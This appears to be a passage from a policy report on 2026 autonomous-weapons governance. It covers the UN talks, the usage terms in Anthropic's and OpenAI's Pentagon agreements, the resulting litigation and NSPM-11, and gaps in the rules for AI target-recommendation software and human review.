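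The final report uses the phrase "control and human judgment". The transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that the four paragraphs on the human role caused so much difficulty that the chair moved them to an informal evening session on the second-last day. Governments then interpreted the wording in their own ways. Turkey said that it set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. A week later, at the preparatory meeting covered by the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia called human control an important element of compliance with the law but wanted each state to decide on its form. Under such interpretations, a government could accept the phrase without changing how its forces approve targets.

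### From the September report to the November conference

The expert group held its last two sessions in March and from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Delegates stopped the clock on the final evening and finished early on 5 September, so the report is dated 4 September.

States reached consensus partly by deleting text. The December draft included a request that states refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law. The chair removed a disputed paragraph, which Austria said had dealt with manufacturing and other issues, because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like treaty language while "should" might weaken existing duties. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), further cuts at the end removed design and development, ethical considerations, and references to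 predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Losing explainability and traceability matters particularly for human review, because a person who cannot find out why a system chose a target has little basis for rejecting it.

Governments judged the result by what they hoped to do with it. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, but wanted to use the text as the basis for a treaty. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. A year earlier, Brazil had spoken for 42 states. Russia also welcomed the report, but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions and said autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. China asked for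 a "mutually acceptable" mandate for the next stage, without mentioning a treaty, and Britain wanted a mandate that preserved the consensus. India has long argued that a binding treaty would be premature.

At the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to begin negotiating a treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. After an all-night session that ended on 21 November, the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could view it negatively.

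Press accounts differ somewhat on who prevented a stronger result. The Guardian, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), emphasised Russia's objections. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blamed both Russia and the United States. Jurist's account fits the September session better, since both countries had pressed for cuts there. The conference did make some progress by asking for an instrument rather than only its elements, but members must still adopt it by consensus and it may carry no legal obligations. Austria had warned in September that another round of deliberation would not settle the questions the experts had left open.

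Supporters of a treaty can also go to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with Russia and India among the opponents. A second, in December 2024, passed by 166 votes to 3 and led to consultations in New York the following May. The United States had supported the first, but in a committee vote in November 2025 it joined Russia in opposing a further resolution, which 156 states supported. These resolutions are not binding, but the Assembly can also adopt treaties. In 2013 it approved the Arms Trade Treaty by vote after a consensus conference had failed. A treaty on autonomous weapons adopted this way would bind only the countries that joined it, and Russia and the United States would be unlikely to join.

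### Software that recommends targets

The Geneva texts mostly leave out software that finds targets for people to approve. SIPRI reports an argument that the expert group could have discussed such software because the group's mandate covers emerging technologies "in the area of" lethal autonomous weapons. But SIPRI concluded that the group's draft characterisation would not cover AI decision-support systems. The final version still covers only systems that can act without an operator's intervention, which excludes programs that can only display a recommendation.

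Sari's analysis suggests an exception when an army connects its targeting software to weapons so that the whole network *could* find and attack a target by itself. The software might then count as part of an autonomous weapon system, even if the army keeps a person in the loop. This reading depends on the disputed phrase "operating together", and governments that dislike it can cite the chair's assurance that the phrase changed nothing. The draft's clause on automation bias also applies only to autonomous weapons. An analyst approving a long list of recommended targets is at least as exposed to that bias, but the clause doesn't cover this work unless the software is part of such a weapon.

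Other discussions cover this software, but none has produced binding rules. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain, which asked for a report focused on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. A follow-up resolution in 2025 provided for informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. Outside the UN, the Netherlands and South Korea started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits in 2023, which cover military AI generally, including its use in decisions. About sixty countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed the non-binding "Blueprint for Action" at the 2024 summit in Seoul. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China signed.

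## What AI companies' policies and contracts prohibit

Like governments, companies that supply armed forces with AI models can limit how the models are used, because customers must accept the companies' terms. In 2026 the American company Anthropic refused to drop two such limits, and the Pentagon excluded it from military contracts.

An AI company's usage policy sets out what customers may not do with its models. Bans on autonomous weapons in these policies and in military contracts vary greatly in effect, depending on which act a clause bars, what a person must do to make the act permissible, who judges whether the person did it, and whether the company could see or stop a breach.

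### Anthropic's terms for ordinary customers

Anthropic's strictest wording is in its *Usage Policy*, which covers everyone who uses Claude, the company's language model, unless a government contract provides otherwise. The policy prohibits developing or operating software for weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement", and it prohibits fitting weapons to drones. Human approval does not make these uses permissible. A start-up that used Claude to rank targets would break the policy even if officers then studied each target for an hour. Anthropic decides whether a customer has broken the rules, and it can suspend or end access.

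This wording is newer than the dispute with the Pentagon. *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, gives the policy's effective date as 12 November 2026 and lists new weapons provisions among the changes.

The policy also sets a fairly demanding standard of human review, but only for civilian decisions, because it prohibits weapons work altogether. If Claude recommends refusing a loan or rejecting a job applicant, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation before anyone acts on it. That person needs the training or experience to evaluate the recommendation and the authority to change it. If a machine acts on Claude's output without human approval and could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to watch and stop it at any time. The machine must also stop or stay in a safe state if it loses its connection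 to Anthropic. The rule for recommendations resembles having a human in the loop, and the rule for machines resembles having a human on the loop.

Anthropic may adjust the restrictions in its public policy for "certain governmental customers" if it judges the contract's limits and safeguards adequate, so the policy doesn't reliably show what the US military could do with Claude.

### The limits in Anthropic's Pentagon terms

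The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the dispute in August 2026. According to its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January the military terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the second prohibition in public on 26 February. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, used the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" for weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and choose and attack their targets automatically. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.)

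Amodei's definition is narrower than the Pentagon's, which includes weapons that an operator supervises. His covers only weapons that take humans out of the loop "entirely", and a supervising operator is arguably still partly in the loop. His definition also excludes weapons if the machine selects the targets and a person approves them.

The wording therefore does not rule out using Claude to recommend targets. Suppose Claude read a night's intelligence reports and listed 200 vehicles to attack in order of priority, and an officer approved the whole list early the next morning. Claude would have done most of what people ordinarily call selecting targets, but a human would have been in the loop and no weapon would have engaged by itself. Nothing in the statement suggests that Anthropic overlooked such cases. Amodei listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among Claude's existing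 military uses, and called partially autonomous weapons "like those used today in Ukraine" vital to the defence of democracy.

The definition also sets no minimum for what the human must do. Anthropic requires a trained reviewer with real authority when Claude recommends refusing a mortgage, but its published position on weapons requires only that somebody be in the loop. The private negotiations may have gone further, since on 15 January Amodei sent the Pentagon a detailed explanation of proposed guardrails.

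Anthropic's main reason for the limit was technical. Amodei wrote that today's frontier models "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that such weapons would need guardrails that do not yet exist. He did not rule out the weapons permanently. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but he said the department had not accepted.

The reliability argument also applies to some weapons outside the definition. An attentive reviewer may notice when a model mistakes a crane for a rocket launcher. If the reviewer approves everything, the model's error rate matters about as much as it would in an autonomous weapon. Anthropic could fairly reply that it can test how often Claude is wrong but cannot test how carefully an officer reads a screen. It would also have been hard to ban all targeting support without restricting the intelligence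 work that the company wanted to do.

Anthropic could not have enforced even the narrow rule, so in practice the department would have judged its own compliance. The district court called the rule "a purely contractual limit" and found that the company could not directly see how the department used its model. A monitor in Claude Gov, the version for national security users, records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

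### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026 and published extracts the next day. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three red lines, one of which is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems."

The contract clause is narrower than the red line. It allows the department to use the system for "all lawful purposes", but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The word "independently" probably excludes cases in which a person approves the model's choices. The final condition matters more, because it limits the prohibition to cases where other rules already require human control. Since the department writes some of those rules, it can change what the clause prohibits without asking OpenAI.

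Those rules required little when the parties signed. Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", which US officials distinguish from control. On a strict reading, the directive may not require "human control" of an autonomous weapon, and the clause would add almost nothing to existing law. If "human control" is instead read loosely to mean the directive's standard, the department would still decide what level of judgment was appropriate.

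If senior officials approve a drone under the directive to search a valley for tanks of a certain model, no operator has to pick out the tank. OpenAI's clause would not require an operator to do so either. If the department later dropped its rule about human judgment, the clause would prohibit less.

OpenAI denies this last point, arguing that later changes could not loosen the limits because the contract refers to the laws and policies on autonomous weapons "as they exist today". *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concludes that this argument "appears to be incorrect", citing the published wording, 150 years of Supreme Court precedent and a foundational treatise on contract law.

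The wording mostly supports them. The directive's date, 25 January 2023, appears in the sentence about testing AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, but not in the sentence about human control. The drafters could have specified the edition in both, so the omission weakens OpenAI's reading. However, a court would see the whole contract and might find something in it that supports the company.

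The clause also prohibits the model from taking over "other high-stakes decisions that require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same rules. If department policy requires a commander to accept an estimate of civilian deaths, the model may not accept it in the commander's place. This protects the formal step of approval, but a commander who agrees with the model after four seconds still meets the requirement.

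On 2 March, OpenAI announced an amendment on surveillance. The new text opens with a reference to applicable laws and forbids the department to intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. The amendment did not change the weapons clause, which contains no comparably direct prohibition.

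OpenAI relies more on technical arrangements than Anthropic did. It supplies the models only through the cloud and does not install them on "edge devices", such as a computer inside a drone. It runs its own safety software, including classifiers (programs that detect prohibited uses), and has employees with security clearances working alongside the government. OpenAI claims these arrangements let it verify independently that the department respects the red lines. It can end the contract if the department breaks the terms.

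These arrangements should let OpenAI see more of what its customer does than Anthropic could. OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would require edge deployment. That is persuasive for a drone that must keep working after losing its radio link, but less so for a network in which a model in a data centre chooses targets and sends their coordinates to weapons elsewhere. The cloud restriction does little to limit target recommendation, since staff can do that work at a desk with a good connection. A classifier might detect a request to rank targets, but not how carefully anyone read the answer.

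### Google, xAI and "any lawful use"

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Much less is public about the terms that Google and xAI accepted than about the other two companies' terms. Google once had a stricter rule than any of the others. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it removed that pledge in February 2025.

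The Pentagon's default term gives some idea of what the two companies' contracts probably contain. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". In February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised concerns like Anthropic's. He was bargaining, so his claim is weak evidence about any particular company. OpenAI wrote that several other leading labs generally shared its red lines, and it asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to all of them.

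A contract with only the default clause allows any lawful use. The law of war requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, but it does not specify that a person must approve each one. The customer's lawyers would normally decide whether a use was lawful.

| Terms | Act barred | Human role that makes it permissible | Who judges | Can the company see or stop a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
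| Anthropic's public policy | Software for weapons, including targeting | None | Anthropic | Often, by monitoring use and ending access |
| Anthropic's Pentagon terms, early 2026 | Lethal autonomous warfare | Apparently any person in the loop | In practice, the department | No direct view and no technical means |
| OpenAI's Pentagon agreement | Independently directing autonomous weapons where rules require human control | Whatever the rules require | Mainly the department, which writes some of the rules | OpenAI claims it can verify use, and it can end the contract |
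| "Any lawful use" alone | Unlawful use | Whatever the law requires | The department, in the first instance | Depends on how the company supplies the model |

### Reliability and the vendor's veto

The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits regardless of whether Claude was reliable. According to the district court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

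A good argument for this is that voters can remove a president and Congress can question a general, but neither has the same power over a software company. Joel Thayer, quoted in America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier that becomes embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Commanders who plan an operation around a tool need to know that its maker will not object halfway through.

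Amodei conceded in his statement that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. He described the weapons limit as a judgment about the product, based on what Anthropic knew about its models' failures. A manufacturer can similarly refuse to sell a lorry engine for use in a helicopter without claiming authority over military decisions. The comparison fits the surveillance limit less well, because Amodei defended that limit mainly by arguing that mass surveillance is incompatible with democratic values.

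The two sides could therefore have agreed about Claude's error rate and still disagreed about who should act on it. The Pentagon has its own tests for autonomous weapons. If those tests are rigorous, an unreliable model will fail them and Anthropic's clause is redundant. If officials waive the senior review or accept weak evidence, the clause could be the only thing left to keep such a model out of a weapon. As far as outsiders could tell, the clause had not yet blocked anything. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* said that, as far as the company knew, its exceptions had not affected any government mission. In April, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) noted that the department was not publicly known to be using any frontier model within an autonomous weapon.

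### From the January memo to the exclusion of Claude

In autumn 2025, before Hegseth's January memo, Pentagon officials discussing a wider deployment of Claude told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. The company agreed to drop all but two. From 4 December, Amodei exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The memo then made the demand a general rule, in a section on replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

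The January raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, seems to have sharpened the disagreement. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that US forces used Claude in the raid. Anthropic reportedly asked the department how it was using the model, and officials began to worry that the company might try to restrict operations it disliked. Amodei maintained that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

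Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was treating Anthropic as a danger to national security and Claude as essential to it. He refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience accede".

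On 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered the designation and said military contractors could not do business with the company. Anthropic replied that the law let him restrict only the contractors' work for the Pentagon. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

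Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice by email the next day. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the department's chief information officer ordered staff on 6 March to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

### Two courts, two results

Hegseth had used two different procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, arguing in both that the government was punishing it for its views. The district court in California issued a preliminary injunction in Anthropic's favour on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It nevertheless described Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses as the "impetus" for Hegseth's decision. Civil Rights Litigation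 Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the supply of AI during a war.

The district court issued its full decision on 27 August, and Anthropic won on nearly every claim. The government had argued that the company might sabotage its models through hidden access, but it backed away from this argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left only its claim that it could no longer trust Anthropic. The court found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising them and had denied it a fair process. It also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the ban, telling Anthropic that "we are very close here". The ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude,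 because nobody disputed that it could choose another vendor.

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit decided the other case for the Pentagon, which Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called a victory for President Trump. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued integration of Claude as a national-security risk under a 2018 supply-chain law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Anthropic's victory in California concerned a designation under a different law, so it did not undo the company's exclusion under the 2018 law.

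On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to the summary in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November, and no decision had appeared by early December.

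In both cases, the courts have been deciding how the government may treat a company that insists on limiting "lethal autonomous warfare." Neither case is likely to settle what that phrase means or how much a human reviewer must do.

### The vendor terms in NSPM-11

While both cases were pending, the White House issued rules that could affect every AI supplier. Section 2(c) of NSPM-11, the national security memorandum of 5 June, requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary has "the capability to prevent use of" an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable or degrade such a system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They can do this "through contractual clauses or other means".

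Section 3(b) directs the defense secretary and the heads of other agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. This includes contracts in which such a company is only a subcontractor, which matters because the Pentagon has used Claude through other firms' platforms. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. Breaking Defense cited the NSA's use of Claude Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model, as a case in which the memorandum allows an exception.

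Lawyers and journalists took these sections to be aimed at usage restrictions. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes section 3(b) as ordering the termination of contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The administration probably did intend to target such restrictions, but section 2(c) refers to the *capability* to prevent use. Anthropic's old limits gave it no such capability, since it could neither monitor the department nor switch Claude off. OpenAI's arrangement is harder to reconcile with the text, because a company that runs the model on its own terms and can update the safety software may well be able to block a military request.

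If agencies apply section 2(c) literally, they will restrict most the safeguards that work. A company could still write a prohibition into its contract, but it could not enforce it during an operation. The government's worry is legitimate, since a classifier that wrongly blocked a request during a battle could lead to deaths. Agencies could perhaps address that worry by letting a supplier monitor use and report violations without being able to block anything, an arrangement that section 2(c) does not appear to forbid.

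The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* distinguishes who controls a deployed system from what that system may lawfully do. NSPM-11 settled the first question in the government's favour. For weapons, it left the second to the update of Directive 3000.09, which may also determine what "requires human control" means in OpenAI's contract.

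## Why software that recommends targets falls outside the definitions

A person can choose a target that software has already found in very different ways, and these definitions and clauses hardly distinguish between them.

### One program, four ways of using it

Suppose an army has a program that searches drone video and intercepted radio signals for rocket launchers. Each night it produces 100 locations, and ten of them are wrong: cranes, fuel lorries, a fairground ride. The army could use the list in any of these ways:

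- Leads: an analyst treats each location as a tip, sends a drone for a second look, checks older pictures and writes the case for or against an attack.
- Studied approval: the program assembles the case, and an officer spends twenty minutes on each one with the original video to hand.
- Batch approval: the officer receives all 100 locations as a single list and approves it in thirty seconds.
- Direct link: the army connects the program to a missile launcher, which fires at each location as it arrives, and nobody approves anything.

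Under Directive 3000.09, the officer who approves the batch has selected the targets. The list contains 100 particular vehicles rather than a general class such as "any rocket launcher", and the officer has identified each one for engagement. Under the Red Cross definition, the officer's approval counts as human intervention. The approval also satisfies Anthropic's Pentagon terms by keeping a person in the loop, and it means the model does not act "independently", the word used in OpenAI's clause.

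| How the army uses the program | US directive | Red Cross | Anthropic's Pentagon terms | OpenAI's Pentagon agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Allowed | Allowed |
| Studied approval | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Allowed | Allowed |
| Batch approval | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Allowed | Allowed |
| Direct link | Autonomous, if program and launcher count as one system | Autonomous | Barred | Barred only where other rules require human control |

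Even when the software sends coordinates directly to a missile, it is slightly uncertain whether the US definition covers them, because the missile only flies to the coordinates it receives and the program that chose them is not a weapon. CSIS had enough doubt to propose rewriting the definition, though it seems natural to treat the two as one system.

Anthropic's public usage policy is the exception to this pattern because it rules out all four uses, though a government contract can replace it. The narrower Pentagon terms did not cover the two problems that seem to have troubled the company most, both of which can arise with a human in the loop. According to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026), one Anthropic official's chief worry was that the company had not validated its model for compiling targeting lists. Staff also feared that people without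 the training to evaluate the model's output might rely on it.

### Two gaps in the directive

The US directive misses batch approval for two separate reasons, and closing one gap would leave the other open.

Paragraph 1.1.b(7) of the Department of Defense directive excludes "Autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems." A program that puts locations on a map does not launch weapons, so it falls under this exclusion. Another line excludes unarmed platforms, such as the drone that filmed the trucks. The directive's rules on human judgment, testing and displays therefore apply to the missile, even if it is only semi-autonomous, but not to the program that chose where it would go. A lawyer might argue that software that sends locations to a launcher all day has become part of the weapon system, a term defined in a separate Pentagon dictionary, but officials have little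 reason to adopt such a broad reading.

The other gap is in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which depends on who decides to select a target, not on how well that person can decide. If the Pentagon deleted paragraph 1.1.b(7), the program and launcher would still count as semi-autonomous under batch approval. The program's designers would then have to allow for human judgment, which would be an improvement, but the three senior officials who review autonomous weapons would still not examine the program.

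Newer software will probably make both provisions harder to apply. Just Security cites the company Scale AI's idea of "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan, test and carry out multi-step actions and propose courses of action to commanders. It is unclear where such agents would fall in the Pentagon's categories. The article also suggests that autonomy may no longer lie mainly in the weapon as individual weapons become parts of a larger network.

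### Formal and functional autonomy

The word "autonomous" usually covers two properties. A system is formally autonomous if its procedure has no step at which a person approves the attack. It is functionally autonomous if people rarely change what the machine would have done, including when the machine is wrong. An officer can establish formal autonomy by reading the procedure, but functional autonomy is a matter of degree, and somebody has to measure it.

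The useful measure is the catch rate, the share of the machine's wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects. Suppose, using invented figures, that the program wrongly recommends ten vehicles. If the analyst who works from leads catches nine, the army attacks one wrong vehicle. If the officer with twenty minutes per case catches seven, it attacks three. An officer who approves the whole list in thirty seconds may catch none, so the army attacks all ten, as it would with the direct link. Two systems on opposite sides of the legal line can therefore produce the same strikes.

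A high approval rate does not by itself prove that review is nominal. An officer who approves 98 of 100 targets has done excellent work if the other two were the only mistakes. If ten of the 100 were mistakes, an officer who rejected ten targets at random would look diligent but would catch only one of the mistakes on average.

Batch approval still has some advantages over the direct link. The officer might notice that tonight's list has 5,000 entries, or postpone all the attacks because a ceasefire is near. There is also a named person to question afterwards. These safeguards help prevent gross failures and badly timed attacks, but they do little to protect an individual such as the driver of the ninth crane.

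Even in an ordinary air campaign, a commander may sign a long target list quickly, but only after people have done the slow checking that deliberate targeting involves. In the batch example, the thirty-second review is the only check. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that conventional planning has built-in checks and balances because it involves many people with different expertise. Software may weigh the same factors, but Clark thinks it is almost impossible to understand how the software reached its answer.

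*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that automation bias and short decision times "systematically transform nominal supervision into rubber-stamping". Whether "systematically" is justified depends on experiments with actual reviewers. The distinction between formal and functional autonomy holds even if the claim isn't true everywhere, because it requires only that approval vary in quality, which nobody seriously disputes.

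Official assurances usually concern whether a system is formally autonomous. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That would be equally true of an analyst who has an afternoon to review a target and an officer who has thirty seconds.

### The case for leaving the definitions alone

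Those who want weapons rules to cover only weapons have a good argument. Senior reviewers under Directive 3000.09 check that a weapon keeps within limits of time and area, that operators can deactivate it and that an enemy cannot easily tamper with it. Some of these checks would suit any military software, but a program that ranks locations has no engagement to break off. There is also an important difference between a machine that can kill someone by itself and one that cannot. Ross Coffman, a retired American general, told the military news site Task & Purpose that the worrying systems are those that adversaries are developing, such as a weapon that fires automatically when its sensor detects movement. It would be hard to write sensible treaty rules for a category that included both this weapon and a map display.

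The law of war applies to a target recommendation in the same way whether it comes from a program, an informer or a satellite analyst. If the officer could feasibly have checked the 100 locations and did not, approving the batch may well breach the duty of precautions, however the directive classifies the software. The Pentagon also has its own standards. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page manual on identifying and approving targets, which warns in bold type that carelessness in developing them can have "negative strategic repercussions". Under the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI, personnel are to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for what they deploy.

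This argument is right about responsibility but weaker on prevention. According to CNN, the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but does not explicitly limit where AI may be used in the kill chain. Investigators usually apply the duty of precautions after an attack, if at all, whereas a weapons review happens before troops receive the system. An army could use batch approval for months before anyone established that it was unlawful. The 2016 manual also predates Project Maven, the Pentagon's first large effort to find targets with AI, so its standards were written with human analysts in mind.

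Internal guidelines are also weak because projects do not always follow them closely. Officials acknowledged this about Pentagon projects that use AI, some of them for target recognition. Eisner (2026) reported the acknowledgment in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, which covers an October report on the projects by a congressional watchdog.

The objection that a broader definition would cover too much software is harder to answer. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon set rules for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". That describes the launcher-finding program, but it could also describe much routine staff software. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, proposes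 decision-support tools for resupplying artillery units with ammunition and for planning daily air sorties. An ammunition planner affects which guns can fire tomorrow, so it arguably influences the use of force. If each such tool needed the same review as an autonomous weapon, staff might keep using spreadsheets, which would not make civilians any safer.

A rule could avoid most of this by covering a function instead of a type of software. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the US National Defense University, would allow AI more freedom in sorting intelligence and classifying sensor data, but would require "immediate human evaluation and approval" when a system designates a target. Under this approach, the ammunition planner would need no special review, but the launcher program would need it when a location on a map becomes a candidate for attack. Requiring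 evaluation as well as approval is useful because the officer with thirty seconds approves the list without evaluating it.

### The revised targeting doctrine of April 2026

If doctrine is supposed to govern recommendations, its content matters, but the Pentagon has not published its latest version. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that the department had approved a revised "Joint Targeting" doctrine in April. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of the internal documents. Under the existing procedures, a human operator initiates each action. The new text envisages systems in which AI could start some steps while a person supervises.

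Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, an article on a software company's blog, quotes the key phrase as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The article takes this to mean that commanders will watch machine-initiated strikes and may have only seconds to veto them, but it gives no source for the veto. The phrase also fits programs that don't launch attacks, such as one that sends a drone back for a second look at a truck, or one that nominates the truck as a target and waits for an officer. The system becomes an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, fully subject to Directive 3000.09, only if the program also launches the attack unless someone stops it.

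In response, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that its AI tools do not autonomously select and strike targets, and that military personnel keep control of each engagement. This rules out a direct link from target selection to strike, at least for tools now in use. It does not show whether personnel study each target before approving it or approve targets in batches, because in neither case does the machine both select and strike. A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the revision took several years and drew on lessons from operations.

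Wondrasek also quotes a warning in the doctrine against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". This suggests that doctrine can address the quality of review as well as its existence. But the latest public edition dates from 2018, so outsiders cannot tell whether the warning comes with a requirement, such as a minimum time or a second reviewer, or is only advice. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) asks governments to set out in doctrine how they will maintain the standard of civilian protection when they use AI. The concern is that the standard will gradually fall as forces get used to limited human judgment and treat probabilities as legal assessments. Such a decline is difficult to detect when the doctrine is unpublished.

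### Whether decision support needs its own rules

Some scholars doubt that a better rule about final approval would be enough. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* argues that AI systems introduce "distributed agency", in which people and machines both shape what happens, at many points and through many connected systems. It therefore resists treating human-machine interaction as a straightforward problem to solve. In the launcher example, an engineer decided how closely a vehicle must resemble a launcher before the program reports it. The program set the order of the list and selected the picture shown beside each entry. By the time the officer looks at number 60, these earlier choices have settled much of the outcome.

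This is a fair description of how targeting works, and it fits Ekelhof's finding that selection is spread across the whole process. It is less helpful to someone drafting a rule, who must assign duties to particular people at particular moments. *Targeting at Machine Speed*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, takes the more practical position that doctrine for AI-enabled targeting must specify the points at which humans have to intervene. The two views are compatible if some of these points come early. For instance, a commander could be required to approve both the threshold for reporting a launcher and the resulting list.

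Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to six bills on military AI that US senators introduced in 2026. It questions whether operators exercise meaningful control if they approve a system's final outputs without examining the data, assumptions and intermediate steps behind them. Batch approval clearly fails this standard. Studied approval is a closer case, because the officer sees the original video but not why the program passed over other trucks.

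The House proposal would amend Directive 3000.09 to cover planning and target recommendation, which Clark called a "big change". The amendment would close the gap left by paragraph 1.1.b(7). It would not have to reclassify any software as an autonomous weapon, which partly answers the objection that weapons rules should be about weapons. William Bender, a retired Air Force general and former chief information officer, thought the use of AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum", but worried that officials would be slow to loosen the restrictions as the technology improved.

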